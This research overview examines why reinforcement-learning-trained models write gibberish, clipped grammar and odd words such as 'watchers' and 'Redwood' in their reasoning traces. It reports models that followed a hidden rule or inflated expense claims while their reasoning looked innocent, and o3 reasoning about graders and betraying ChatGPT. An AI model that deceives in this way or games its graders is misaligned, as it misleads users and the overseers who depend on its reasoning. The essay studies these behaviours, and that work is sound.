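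TACO raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks by between 2.2 and 3.2 percentage points for four models. When Lou and colleagues doubled the length of training, accuracy on a set of competition problems eventually fell under GRPO but kept rising under TACO. Reducing the credit of randomly chosen tokens instead gave 27.0% on one model, compared with 31.7% for TACO, so it matters which tokens lose credit. However, TACO reduces credit but not blame, so it lowers the probability of even a rare token unrelated to success, which goes beyond correcting an upward bias. Its benefits therefore show that surprising tokens do harm in training, but not that GRPO was making them more likely on average.

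Meta saw strange text increase during a large training run. According to *CWM* (2025), the paper on the Code World Model, gibberish usually lowers the reward, so it becomes rarer at the start of reinforcement learning. It can increase again later as training reinforces some successful attempts that contain it, especially when the model works as an agent on software problems. These attempts could run to 128 turns and 131,000 tokens, giving stray tokens many chances to appear.

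Meta stopped the increase by rejecting any attempt that contained a token meeting two conditions. The token had to be among the last 28,000 or so entries in the 128,256-token vocabulary, which are generally the rarest, and its probability had to be below about one in 950,000. That is less than a seventh of the probability it would have if the model picked tokens at random.

The filter catches only tokens that were very unlikely when the model drew them, so it would miss a strange word that the model had already learned to write often. Because removing these unlikely tokens was enough to stop gibberish from increasing, the increase probably began with accidents.

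Meta had removed length normalisation, so that can't explain the increase. But it also trained without a KL penalty and sometimes used attempts from versions of the model up to 100 training steps old, which creates another mismatch. Meta mentions the problem only in a list of changes to GRPO and doesn't report how many attempts were gibberish, but its developers had to solve the problem to train their model.

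### The SPAR experiments

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (January 2026) reports a deliberate attempt to produce illegible reasoning. Researchers in the SPAR research programme trained two small models distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They used GRPO, typically with 128 questions per step and five attempts per question. Most of the training used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or Big-Math, a larger set that includes harder ones. The researchers varied the sampling temperature during training, the KL term and the answer length they rewarded.

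High temperature had the clearest effect. On GSM8K, the team trained the smaller model at a temperature of 1.5 with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for randomness. In several runs, accuracy rose or stayed level while strange tokens became steadily more common. Lowering the temperature to 1.3 or removing the bonus left little or no strange text.

The bonus in these runs directly rewarded unlikely text, so they aren't a clean example of an accident turning into a habit. A longer run on about 64,000 Big-Math problems is better evidence because it had no bonus. It used a temperature of 1.5, and the model eventually wrote nonsense even when the researchers sampled from it at a temperature of 1. The model had learned to produce the strange tokens, so turning down the temperature no longer removed them all.

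In one trace from that model, the task is to add six new walnut trees to the four already in a park. The model writes "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees after planting", with the hex code for white in place of the word "I". Other fragments replace the openings of sentences, but the sum, 4 + 6 = 10, is clear. Throughout, the researchers found that the strange tokens mostly stood in for filler words and that a small amount of readable reasoning was enough to solve the problem. They concluded that the model had learned to ignore the gibberish and was not using it as a code.

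That reading fits the transcripts, but the problems were easy, and the team didn't run the more rigorous test it suggests, which is to retrain a model on cleaned traces. The temperature also damaged the final answers, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the contrast between strange reasoning and clean answers seen in larger models.

The same strange tokens kept appearing in runs with different random seeds. The most common included "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and a Chinese phrase for "does not mean". Luck alone is a poor explanation, because it should favour different tokens in each run. These tokens may have been unusually likely in the original model, so that every run sampled them often, or some bias may have favoured them. The researchers suggest checking the original model's probabilities. The result also shows that words can recur without having a meaning, so repetition alone does not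 show that the words o3 repeats mean something.

When sampled at a temperature of 1, the model trained at 1.5 wrote more readable text on the problems it got wrong than a comparison model trained at 1. This puzzled the researchers, who tentatively suggest that the model trained at 1.5 first learned to sharpen its probabilities to cope with the high temperature, and only later learned to tolerate noise.

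A similar sequence could explain Meta's observation. At first, stray tokens confuse the model and lead to wrong answers, so training makes them rarer. Attempts that carry on sensibly after a stray token also earn more reward, so the model gets better at ignoring such tokens. Once they no longer hurt its answers, training does little to suppress them, and chance or a small bias can make them more common. Neither study tested this explanation, but it predicts that a model should get better at tolerating inserted nonsense before it starts writing more of its own.

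The KL experiments used coefficients from −0.1 to 0.1, where a negative coefficient rewards the model for moving away from the original. With negative coefficients, the models often solved the problem in readable English and then repeated punctuation or a boxed answer hundreds of times. This was an easy way to earn the reward for being different without disturbing the reasoning. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, models trained with a coefficient such as −0.05 often stayed readable to the end, perhaps because they rarely sampled nonsense that training could reinforce.

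When the researchers asked a model why it kept repeating its boxed answer, it mostly went over the problem again. They took this as a sign that the repetitions weren't part of a code the model could explain. This evidence is weak because small models are poor at explaining their own behaviour anyway.

Training a model to meet a target length is the most direct test of whether pressure to be brief produces a compressed dialect. In one such test, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus usually 0.002 for each token above or below the target, so missing the target by 500 tokens lowered the reward as much as a wrong answer did. After 8,000 training examples with targets of either 10 or 500 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model used about 270 tokens on the 10-token problems and got 86.5% of them right, compared with 88.8% on the 500-token problems. Its shorter responses were still in ordinary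 English.

Harsher budgets made the model stop reasoning. After about 30,000 examples with a target of 50 tokens, it mostly wrote statements such as "The difference in their race times is known" and guessed. Reducing the target more gradually produced answers of about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell to 47% from a peak of 80%. The researchers found no good example of reasoning that was compressed beyond legibility but still useful. This is only modest evidence against the private shorthand explanation, because a much larger model trained for longer might find a shorthand that these models couldn't.

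Pressure to write longer traces may be more likely to produce nonsense. A commenter on the study had trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast events, a task too hard for it. Its reasoning kept getting shorter, so the commenter penalised traces outside a set range of lengths. A range centred on 600 tokens gave normal text, 1,000 gave strange text and 1,600 gave complete gibberish. Higher temperatures made the problem worse. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but a simple explanation is that the reward favoured longer traces and the model had nothing useful to add.

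### Vestigial reasoning

Text can also remain in reasoning traces after it stops being useful. Caleb Biddulph, in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, compares such text to vestigial organs. Unlike a spandrel, a vestige may once have helped. Biddulph argues that readers should ask why a kind of trace coincided with high reward during training, rather than how it helps the model now.

Biddulph's main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, in which Arditi and colleagues used GRPO to train a model to approve or reject loan applications. They rewarded the model for following a hidden rule, such as favouring applicants of one nationality. The model learned to follow the rule but often wrote about other things in its reasoning.

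Suppose the hidden rule is to approve applicants whose net income is negative. A model that discusses income will probably treat a high income as a good sign and make the wrong decision. If it discusses the applicant's master's degree instead, it has a better chance of being right by accident, so training favours traces that don't dwell on income. Across many such rules, Arditi and colleagues found that training tended to make the model mention an attribute more if using it had originally been associated with correct answers, and less if it had been associated with wrong ones.

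Biddulph predicted that the trained model would no longer need its trace, and Arditi tested this by forcing it to give a recommendation immediately. With its usual reasoning, the model followed the hidden rule in 99.5% of cases. Without reasoning, it did so in 73.6% of cases under the original instructions, which still included a request for an analysis, and in 81.3% under instructions to give only a recommendation.

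Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format. The gap of nearly eight points between the two prompts partly supports this explanation, since only their wording differed. But even with the better prompt, the error rate rose from 0.5% to 18.7%. If guessing would score 50%, the model kept a little under two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Most of what it had learned worked without the trace, but the experiment doesn't show that the trace was useless.

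Another test suggests that the trace still had some influence. In a comment under *Do models say what they learn*, a researcher describes freezing the model's reasoning and having it produce a recommendation from there. The recommendation matched the original 85% of the time, but only 75% of the time when the model could add to its reasoning first. In one case, a single extra sentence reversed the decision.

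A commenter on Biddulph's post reported a clearer case. They trained a model to file expense claims, rewarding larger claims but penalising any explicit plan to lie. The model learned to inflate the amounts while its reasoning looked innocent, and it kept inflating them when the commenter scrambled or deleted the reasoning.

In all these cases the surplus text was ordinary English. Vestigial reasoning therefore explains why training may leave useless text in place, but not why any of it would be nonsense. Before training can leave strange tokens in place, the model has to produce them through sampling or some other accident.

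Another commenter on the post doubted that useless reasoning would last long under a length penalty. Biddulph agreed that a penalty would probably remove such reasoning, but worried that the penalty would also encourage the model to hide more meaning in fewer words. Reasoning can shrink during training even without such a penalty. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) found that traces grew longer at first as a model learned a task, then became shorter.

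## Dropped words and recurring terms as evidence of a private shorthand

Clipped grammar seems to shorten a trace without losing meaning, unlike spandrels and vestigial text, which take up room without contributing to the answer. For example, "linter complaining" means the same as "The linter is complaining" in fewer words (a linter is a program that checks code for mistakes). The private shorthand explanation is most plausible for clipped grammar and for the small set of odd words that recur in o3's traces, neither of which random sampling explains very well. But clipped sentences may still be understandable to people, and a word can be extremely common in a model's traces without having a settled meaning.

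### How a length penalty favours dropped words

Long traces cost money, so some developers subtract a little reward for every token a model writes. The penalty is the same for each token, but tokens carry very different amounts of information. If a model can predict "the" with 95% certainty, the word carries about 0.07 bits. A digit that could equally well be any of the ten carries 3.3 bits. The model can therefore drop the article to avoid a penalty at almost no risk, but dropping the digit will probably ruin the answer.

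A tiny length penalty can have a large effect under GRPO. Suppose a model gets all eight attempts at a problem right. Four attempts use clipped grammar and take 9,000 tokens each, and the other four take 10,000. Without a penalty, all the advantages are zero. A penalty of 0.00001 per token lowers the rewards from 1 to 0.91 and 0.90, which gives a standard deviation of 0.005 and advantages of +1 and −1. Training then favours clipped attempts over full ones as strongly as it would favour right answers over wrong ones in an evenly split group. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a penalty ten times smaller would give the same advantages.

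Attempts also differ in length for reasons unrelated to grammar, which weakens the push toward clipped writing. If those other differences have a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens, the clipped attempts have an average advantage of about 0.24 and the others about −0.24. Training still steadily favors clipped writing, whereas the pushes for and against a useless token mostly cancel.

In a 2026 post, 1a3orn looked for clipped grammar in traces from DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. The test problems were puzzles about the order of several events, each named after an animal. The model wrote mostly complete sentences early in a trace, but later left out verbs and even spaces. As traces went on, forms of "to be" made up a smaller share of the words at every temperature tested, and punctuation with no space after it, as in "1,2,3,4",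 became more common.

The penalty can't fully explain this pattern, because it is the same for a token at the start of a trace as for one at the end. The rest may come from context, since a trace that already contains many clipped sentences is likely to continue with another, much as in a loop.

Random sampling is a poor explanation for the dropped words. 1a3orn's excerpts include text generated at temperature 0 that was already missing verbs, so the model itself must have ranked the clipped wording first. At a higher temperature, sampling could occasionally skip an article by picking the noun that follows it. But sampling random enough to do this regularly would also produce wrong nouns, wrong digits and fragments of other languages, whereas V3.2 mostly dropped words that a reader can easily supply. A serving fault is a poor explanation for a similar reason. The bug that made Anthropic's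 servers drop the most probable token could turn "the linter" into "linter", but it would remove names and numbers as readily as articles.

A length penalty doesn't always produce clipped grammar, though. In the SPAR experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model that learned to be brief still wrote ordinary English. A model can also save tokens by explaining less or checking its work less often. Training can only strengthen the kinds of brevity that already appear in the model's attempts.

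A length penalty doesn't fit o3 very well either. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz told Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research that the traces often repeat the whole question word for word, and that he would expect a strict length penalty to remove such copying first. Schoen agreed that the reasoning contains a lot of slack. He guessed that the language drifts because nothing in training pushes it back towards standard English.

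Schoen also described GPT-5 and later OpenAI models replacing the last word of a sentence with a blank inside quotation marks, so that the trace mentions something to keep in mind but doesn't name it. This makes no sense as compression, because readers can't restore the word a sentence was leading up to as they could a missing "the". The pattern is too regular to come from random sampling, so it is probably learned, but it isn't shorthand in any useful sense unless the model can somehow recover the missing word.

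### Shorthand copied from human notes

If training had built V3.2's shorthand as an efficient code, the shorthand should save tokens. 1a3orn checked this on a puzzle that V3.2 began by abbreviating each animal's name. Several abbreviations took more tokens than the names they replaced. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, but "Dg" and "Fs" are two. Shortening "Cat" to "Ct" and "Bird" to "Bd" saved nothing, since all four are one token. A later passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 when 1a3orn put the full names back.

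1a3orn concludes that the model is imitating people's hurried notes in its training text. People shorten words to save keystrokes or pen strokes, and a model that has learned this style will shorten the same words whether or not doing so saves tokens.

V3.2's occasional Chinese supports the same conclusion. Most of it makes sense in context, such as the Chinese for "at least" in the middle of an English sentence. But 1a3orn has seen a few cases where a character makes no sense and sounds exactly like one that would. In an example from the LessWrong user faul_sname, a phrase meaning "also don't know" ends in the wrong character, which is pronounced *dào*, just like the right one. People can easily make this mistake on a pinyin keyboard, where they spell out the sound and then pick a character. Since a language model doesn't type, it most likely learned the error from text that people typed.

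The evidence is fairly narrow. A difference of three tokens in one passage is small, and the measurements come from one model on one type of puzzle, although 1a3orn got the same impression from hundreds of traces by other open models. The length penalty could also still be part of the explanation. Reinforcement learning strengthens whole attempts, so it can reinforce the inefficient parts of a style along with the efficient ones. If dropped articles save 1,000 tokens and clumsy abbreviations waste 50, training will favour both because the style saves tokens overall.

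Either way, this shorthand isn't private. "Linter complaining" uses ordinary words in their ordinary senses, and V3.2's traces include an explanation of what "Dg" stands for. Schoen mentions online complaints that two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, also develop their own terminology during long tasks. If a term arises within a single task, a reader with the full trace can find where the model first used it, but the trace won't show where a word got its new sense if that sense changed during training.

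Caleb Biddulph agreed with 1a3orn that models may copy human shorthand, but objected that o3's strings of words look nothing like it. He didn't think o3 had learned them for efficiency, because an efficient writer wouldn't repeat the same word several times in a row. He compared the strings to a language that drifts when nothing constrains it. 1a3orn replied that developers have good reasons to remove an inefficient habit, but conceded that the post hadn't argued against drift. Copying human shorthand therefore explains clipped grammar much better than it explains o3's vocabulary.

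### How often o3's odd words occur

OpenAI and Apollo looked for o3's unusual words by comparing word frequencies in its reasoning with those in general web text from 2017, before language models had written much of the web. "Illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" were far more common in the reasoning, according to *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, The Decoder's news report on their scheming study. A LessWrong commenter who cited the study wrote that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in reasoning on GPQA science questions as on the web.

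Ratios that large are possible only for rare words. A word that makes up 1% of ordinary text can't become more than 100 times as common. If "overshadow" makes up one word in ten million on the web, 60,000 times that rate is about one word in 170, or roughly twice on every printed page.

Loops can inflate such a figure, because a single trace stuck on "overshadow" may contain hundreds of copies, but they probably don't account for all of it. In the interview, Schoen said the odd words started out about as common as they are in web text and became much more common during capabilities training, when he had seen few repeated blocks. 1a3orn at first suspected that the published excerpts were the strangest of perhaps a thousand. After another commenter cited the frequencies, 1a3orn withdrew that claim and accepted that the words are very common, but still doubted that the published passages are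 typical.

Schoen also reported that the strange words appear more often per reasoning token on GPQA than in alignment tests. This counts against deliberate obfuscation, because if the model used the words to hide its reasoning, they should be rarer on GPQA's ordinary science questions.

Word frequencies in o3's reasoning are also far from what uniform random draws would produce. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens writes 10,000 stray tokens, each drawn uniformly from that vocabulary. About 240 different tokens would appear at least twice, and about four would appear at least three times. The chance that even one token would appear four times is about 5%. At the 1.1% rate from the earlier worked example, the model would write 10,000 strays in about 900,000 tokens of reasoning. In one of OpenAI's test environments, o3 used "Redwood" up to about 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens,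 going by a commenter's reading of a published chart. At that rate, the word would appear about 320 times in 900,000 tokens.

Uneven draws at a high temperature could favour a few odd words, but those words wouldn't become more common from one checkpoint to the next unless the sampling settings or the model's probabilities changed. If OpenAI used similar settings throughout, o3 learned these words, though possibly just as tics, like "Schedulers" in the SPAR runs.

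### Common words without a settled meaning

Schoen and his colleagues first hoped to compile a dictionary with one meaning for each of o3's odd words, but they couldn't because the meanings depended too much on context. In the interview, Schoen estimated that the words make good sense about a third of the time and little sense the rest.

Some of the words are steadier than others. The Decoder reports that "watchers" often stood for human overseers, while "illusions" and "overshadow" had no such steady sense. A few uses of "illusions" show how far apart they can be:

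- In a trace about whether developers are overseeing the model, o3 writes that ChatGPT "is designed to disclaim illusions of oversight". This is close to plain English for denying a false impression.
- In another trace, o3 refers to "the final reward of this conversation (makes illusions)". The bracket might be about deception, but a reader could delete it without noticing a gap.
- In a chemistry trace that nostalgebraist posted, o3 is working out the shape of a ring molecule and writes "Simpler: Use bridging illusions." Nobody is deceiving anyone here, and a chemist would learn nothing from the phrase.

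Schoen pointed out that when "illusions" makes sense, its meaning is close to the English one and never something unrelated, such as a truck. He warned that this could be a streetlight effect, because readers recognise the uses that resemble English and can't tell whether the others mean something different. He also finds "disclaim illusions" a little more coherent than "illusions" alone, so some of the meaning may belong to phrases.

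A figure of one third is hard to interpret without a baseline. "Illusions" and "vantage" are vague words, and a charitable reader can make sense of them almost anywhere. Researchers could measure this by swapping o3's odd words among the sentences at random and asking readers which sentences make sense. The readers wouldn't know which ones had been changed. If they accepted nearly as many of the altered sentences as the original ones, the words would have little meaning. A harder test would have one group write definitions from half of the traces and another group apply them to the other half.

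Labenz raised a different objection to the idea of an efficient vocabulary. He argued that a model that needed new terms could give precise meanings to rarely used tokens, and that giving "illusions" many meanings invites confusion, even for the model. Schoen agreed that the usage isn't optimal. His best guess is that training first made the words frequent, for whatever reason, and that the model then found uses for some of them. He gave a newer example from reasoning traces that researchers extracted from commercial models. One model used "gloom" as the opposite of "mania" after noting that it had no solution.

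This is close to 1a3orn's suggestion that a spandrel might later become part of the reasoning. It would also explain why the same word can be meaningful in one sentence and noise in the next, which neither a pure tic nor a deliberately compressed code explains well. But it is an informal judgement by someone who has read a great many traces, and no one has published a count that tests it.

### Words whose reference changed during training

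The best public evidence for changes of meaning comes from OpenAI's metagaming study. It tracks the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in five test environments across checkpoints of o3's capabilities training. For each use, the researchers recorded whether the word referred to something inside the scenario or to an overseer or grader outside it. The model rarely used these words early on, but it later used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario.

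In Schoen's example, a "watcher" or "scoreboard" might at first be whatever checks the answer within the problem, but later the model would write about watchers who might judge its answers as a whole. These words took a lot of manual reading to find. "Illusions" stands out immediately, but "scoreboard" is easy to miss because it seems to fit the story.

The researchers regard this as semantic drift, a change in what the words mean. Alternatively, the words may have kept their meanings while the model started writing about different things. "The referee" means the same in a report on football as in one on boxing, but refers to a different person. "Watchers" are people who watch, whether they are characters in a story or work for OpenAI. Reasoning about graders and oversight increased over the same period, so one would expect words for overseers to refer to real ones more often. The ordinary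 word "reward" also moved in the same direction, which suggests that the change of subject explains at least part of the result.

"Aggregator" fits this alternative less well. The word means something that gathers items together, and a reader wouldn't normally take it to mean a grader, though a specialist might if the grader combines several scores. To test whether the word's meaning changed or the model was just writing about a new subject, researchers could check whether, in passages about outside graders, the model increasingly called them "aggregators" instead of "graders".

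The published result also pools all five environments. If the words became more common mainly in environments where they had always referred to outside graders, the overall share would rise without any word changing its use. According to the study, there was no principled reason to combine these five in particular, though they cover varied tasks.

1a3orn and Schoen disagree about how large these shifts in meaning are. 1a3orn wouldn't be surprised if models gave ordinary words slightly more formal meanings, such as "watchers" for the grader, but says bored nine-year-olds could invent more of a new language than that in five minutes. Schoen replied that the metagaming study shows larger changes than that, and that nobody in the discussion was claiming models invent a language from nothing. 1a3orn's description seems fair for "watchers". The argument for a larger change depends mostly on "Redwood"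 and on words such as "aggregator".

Readers can also misread ordinary words. In one excerpt from the study, o3 reasons about how "the evaluation" might score its reply and then about what "the training environment" might look for, apparently meaning the same thing. It also uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. A reader who takes each word literally might conclude that the model believes it is in training, when it may not be distinguishing training from evaluation. The researchers chose the broad term "metagaming" partly because they couldn't tell which of these situations the model thought it was in.

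### How broadly o3 uses "Redwood"

Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it reported that the model sometimes recognised that it was being evaluated but wrongly attributed the evaluation to groups such as Redwood. OpenAI's metagaming study questions whether this is always a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. Across the five environments, o3 wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

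Most uses of the name have something to do with deception, evaluation or alignment. The name also comes up when o3 claims to have seen similar tasks before, such as ones about mine safety or a pharmaceutical quality bot. It may have made these tasks up.

Brand names often become general terms. Many British people, for example, say they "hoover" their carpets whatever brand of vacuum cleaner they use. If "Redwood" has similarly become a general term for a safety test, that is good evidence of a stable private meaning, and someone who reads the name literally will wrongly conclude that the model is confused about who is testing it.

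But many of the published uses could also be ordinary guesses about a real organisation. One o3 trace includes a guess that a dataset "might come from Redwood RL research" about exploiting oversight. Redwood publishes research on oversight, so this is a reasonable guess for a model trained on text about Redwood, even if it's wrong. Uses that couldn't refer to an organisation would be stronger evidence of a private shorthand, for example if o3 called a test "a redwood" while attributing it to someone else.

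### Whether "Myself" is a separate speaker

OpenAI's models write their reasoning in an analysis channel and their answers in a final channel. They use a capitalized "Myself" where English requires "I". Schoen suspects that "Myself" refers to the persona that writes in the analysis channel, as distinct from ChatGPT, the character that talks to the user. If so, the models are using an ordinary pronoun in a precise sense that outsiders would miss.

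This is almost explicit in some traces. In a test where the instructions forbid using code for intermediate calculations, o3 writes "But Myself (analysis channel) is internal". Schoen finds the distinction clearest in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. By his account, the model reasons that its opponent is probably ChatGPT, that ChatGPT's training will make it cooperate, and that "myself" can therefore betray it.

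Nostalgebraist had the same idea on first seeing "Myself", but later became less sure. Outside the nonsense passages, the uses nostalgebraist had seen seemed interchangeable with "I" or "we". Phrases such as "Myself (the assistant)" also make the supposed distinction less clear, since the assistant is the character that talks to the user. Similarly, in the excerpt about code, o3 ties "Myself" to the analysis channel but soon afterward writes "Myself as ChatGPT may circumvent that".

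Schoen responded with transcripts from before o3's safety training. In one, the model has to say whether its developers are overseeing it, and it tries to predict what ChatGPT would answer, writing "I can approximate ChatGPT's reasoning". The model treats ChatGPT as somebody else, or at least as a character whose behaviour it has to work out. But it calls itself "I" and "we", so the passage supports a distinction between two speakers but doesn't show that "Myself" marks that distinction. Schoen acknowledged that he could release only a few transcripts, and that the prompts complicate matters because they all begin by telling the model that it is ChatGPT.

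He also reports that if someone asks the model about "illusions" in the conversation, it behaves as though it had never seen the odd usage. This would fit two personas with different vocabularies, or a model that can't explain its own habits.

The published excerpts show that o3 sometimes writes about ChatGPT in the third person, but not that "Myself" has a consistent meaning of its own. Anyone with enough transcripts could investigate this by checking whether "Myself" is more common, relative to "I", in passages that contrast the writer with ChatGPT than in other passages.

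### Foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning

Non-Latin script is easier to count than changes of meaning. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, Apollo reports that non-Latin script made up 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens, about 34 times the 0.016% for GPT-5. The rate for Robin Alpha, a version of GPT-5.2, was 0.012%. In a trace of 20,000 tokens, these rates amount to about 110 tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex, three for GPT-5 and two for Robin Alpha.

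The foreign words often fit their sentences. They were more frequent in repetitive loops, but the card gives no separate rate for loops, so most of them could have come from there. For example, if loops made up 1% of the reasoning and half of their tokens were in other scripts, loops would account for 0.5 of the 0.55 percentage points.

Picking words uniformly at random can't explain strange words that fit their context. Sampling can still play a part, because some of a model's lower-ranked candidates make sense. The Chinese word for "therefore" is probably much more likely after an English premise than a random character, so slightly loose sampling could pick it without being loose enough to pick nonsense. The loops are harder to explain this way, because a model usually becomes more confident as it repeats itself, which should make stray words less likely.

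The presence penalty, which Qwen warns can cause language mixing, would explain both observations. It makes words already in the text less likely, so sensible substitutions would be most common where the model was repeating itself. It would explain the difference between models only if it applied to GPT-5.3-Codex and not to GPT-5. Rerunning the model without a penalty would show whether the penalty is the cause.

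A serving fault is a weaker explanation. It can produce characters from the wrong script, as it did in Claude's answers, but there is no obvious reason those characters would have the right meaning.

Training could easily produce the habit of using foreign words even if it has no benefit. A foreign word with the right meaning doesn't disrupt the reasoning, so it could spread through chance or a small bias in the algorithm, like any other harmless token. On this account, the foreign words make sense but are a byproduct of training that serves no purpose. Their frequency in loops is unsurprising if whatever degrades the text also weakens the model's tendency to stay in English.

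The foreign words would count as private shorthand only if they did something that English takes more tokens to do. Some Chinese words do take fewer tokens than their English equivalents, so a length penalty could favour them. But in that case they should cluster where the model is making progress, and Apollo found more of them where it was repeating itself. They also aren't private if they have their dictionary meanings, since a bilingual reader can understand them and a program can translate them. On 1a3orn's account, they would come from notes by bilingual people. Apollo could test this by checking whether some of the Chinese contains the typing errors that pinyin keyboards produce.

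It is hard to tell from OpenAI's later system cards whether the rise continued. Apollo's section of the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, covers deliberate underperformance, covert actions, sabotage and awareness of being tested, but gives no figure for non-Latin script. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of steganography, which means hiding one line of reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. Language mixing is different, because anyone who knows Chinese can understand a Chinese word used in its ordinary sense.

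## Tests of whether the model uses the strange text

A word can recur in a model's traces, and even keep a settled meaning, without affecting its answers. To find out whether a model relies on strange text, researchers have to remove or change the text and check whether accuracy falls. A few people have tried this, mostly with QwQ, and accuracy did fall. But it can fall for several reasons, and only one of them would support the private shorthand explanation.

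### Three senses of "useful"

The strange words may be private shorthand that carries content. If o3 uses "watchers" for its human overseers, for example, deleting the word removes information that later steps may need.

The words may instead let the model do more computation before it answers, since each extra token adds a little. If so, the choice of token doesn't matter, and a row of dots should work as well as a row of words.

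Alternatively, a model trained on traces full of "disclaim" may do worse on a trace without it only because the trace looks unfamiliar, even if the word contributes nothing to the reasoning. Small changes can have this effect too. When one researcher asked a model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without rewording anything, its accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 7%.

People disagree about whether that last kind of dependence counts as use. Jose thinks the strange tokens may trigger steps in which useful reasoning happens, even though the tokens contain none of it, and he called this vestigial reasoning. Biddulph, who coined the term, replied that vestigial text is useless by definition. In his view, such tokens don't trigger anything, but the model gets confused when they are missing. Fabien Roger of Anthropic likewise wouldn't call text useful if the model needs it only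 to keep the trace familiar.

### Tokens that only give time

Meaningless tokens can make some models more accurate. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) put dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer. On a two-fact addition task, 50 counting tokens raised the accuracy of the open model Kimi from 27.3% to 35.6%, and 50 dots raised DeepSeek's from 21.1% to 24.1%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which is consistent with the model using the extra tokens to work on the question.

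Kimi K2.5 could also write the filler itself. When the researchers told it not to reason in words and showed it examples, it produced filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations was 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens, compared with 28.7% without filler.

*Think Fast* (2026) did not find this effect overall across its benchmarks when it gave frontier models counting sequences that ended at numbers from 10 to 1,000. Repeating the question once helped a little, but repeating it more times did not help further.

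The choice of filler can also matter a great deal. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model that had seen ten worked examples got 90.6% of a set of multiplication problems right. Filler made of animal names, fruits or colours reduced its accuracy to nearly zero, partly because the model stopped giving answers in the short format that the examples used. Unrelated words are therefore a bad way to give a model more computing time, at least if it isn't used to them. Training might have taught o3 to tolerate them, but we would then need to explain why training had that effect.

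We can also learn little about long traces from these experiments. The models answered with little or no ordinary reasoning, so a few dozen extra tokens added substantially to their computing time. For a model that has already written 10,000 tokens, another 50 are unlikely to matter much.

### A word can matter without meaning anything

Some words change what a model does next even when they are unrelated to the problem. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied Olmo-3-7B before any reinforcement learning. They fixed the first two tokens of its response, a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay", and let the model write the rest. Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning.

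The word "okay" has no mathematical content, but it opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in a late stage of Olmo's training data. To test whether this association caused the effect, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model on a smaller sample. The model trained on the edited data reached 37.2% accuracy when its responses started with "Chicken" and 38.3% when they started with "Okay". The model trained on the unedited data reached only 2.4% with "Chicken", and on one factorisation problem it invented a question about chicken nuggets. In other contexts, the model trained on the edited data still used "chicken" to mean the bird and the food.

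This is a problem for any test that only removes words. "Chicken" carries no information about the question the retrained model is answering, and any other word could have served the same purpose. Yet deleting it from the start of the model's responses would probably lower accuracy, which might make it look like part of a code. If Adele Lopez's idea is right, some of o3's words put it in a particular mode and would work in much the same way.

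However, the cue helped only near the start. Inserting "Okay" at the first or second paragraph gave 69–71% accuracy, while inserting it at any of the next four gave 23–30%, worse than the 38% with no cue. Strange text tends to appear late in a trace, so if o3's words work as cues, they must work in places where "Okay" made Olmo less accurate. That is possible for a model trained differently, but this experiment doesn't support it.

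### Cutting QwQ's traces short

Jose's main test, in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, removed the strange text from QwQ's traces on the GPQA questions. He cut each trace just before the first piece that GPT-4o had scored 6 or more, closed the reasoning there and made the model answer at once. If all the useful reasoning were in the legible part, the answers should have been nearly as good as before.

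Jose's post reports that QwQ gave 36% more incorrect answers, while the abstract of his paper reports a 53% drop in accuracy. Both figures can describe the same result if they are relative changes. Suppose QwQ originally got 40.4% of the questions right. A 53% drop would leave it with 19% right and raise the share it got wrong from 59.6% to 81%, an increase of 36%. A starting accuracy of about 40% is plausible, since R1 got 36.6% on a similar run. But Jose's grading also allowed partially correct answers, so the real figures may not split neatly into right and wrong.

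Jose concluded that QwQ uses the illegible text. A commenter objected that the cut also removes any readable reasoning after it. The commenter made up a trace that adds 43, 29, 86 and 12 step by step, with the word "marinade" scattered among the sums. The word contributes nothing, but if the trace is cut at the first "marinade", the model has to do the remaining additions without writing them out.

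Jose wondered whether his pieces of about 5,000 characters were too large, because a piece with a high score could still contain plenty of readable text. He repeated the test with pieces of 500 characters and got similar results. Smaller pieces reduce the amount of readable text lost around the cut, but they don't reduce the amount lost after it and may even increase it, because a single high-scoring piece of 500 characters is enough to end the trace, and each trace has about ten times as many pieces that could trigger the cut.

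A fairer comparison would cut readable traces at the same lengths. A model that has to answer halfway through its reasoning will usually do worse, even if that reasoning is clear. The illegible text matters only if cutting it hurts performance more than cutting the same amount of normal reasoning.

The choice of what to cut is also doubtful. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* found that GPT-4o's scores partly reflect language switching, so some of the passages Jose removed may have been sound reasoning in Chinese. The faulty host he used for R1 doesn't directly affect this test, which used QwQ.

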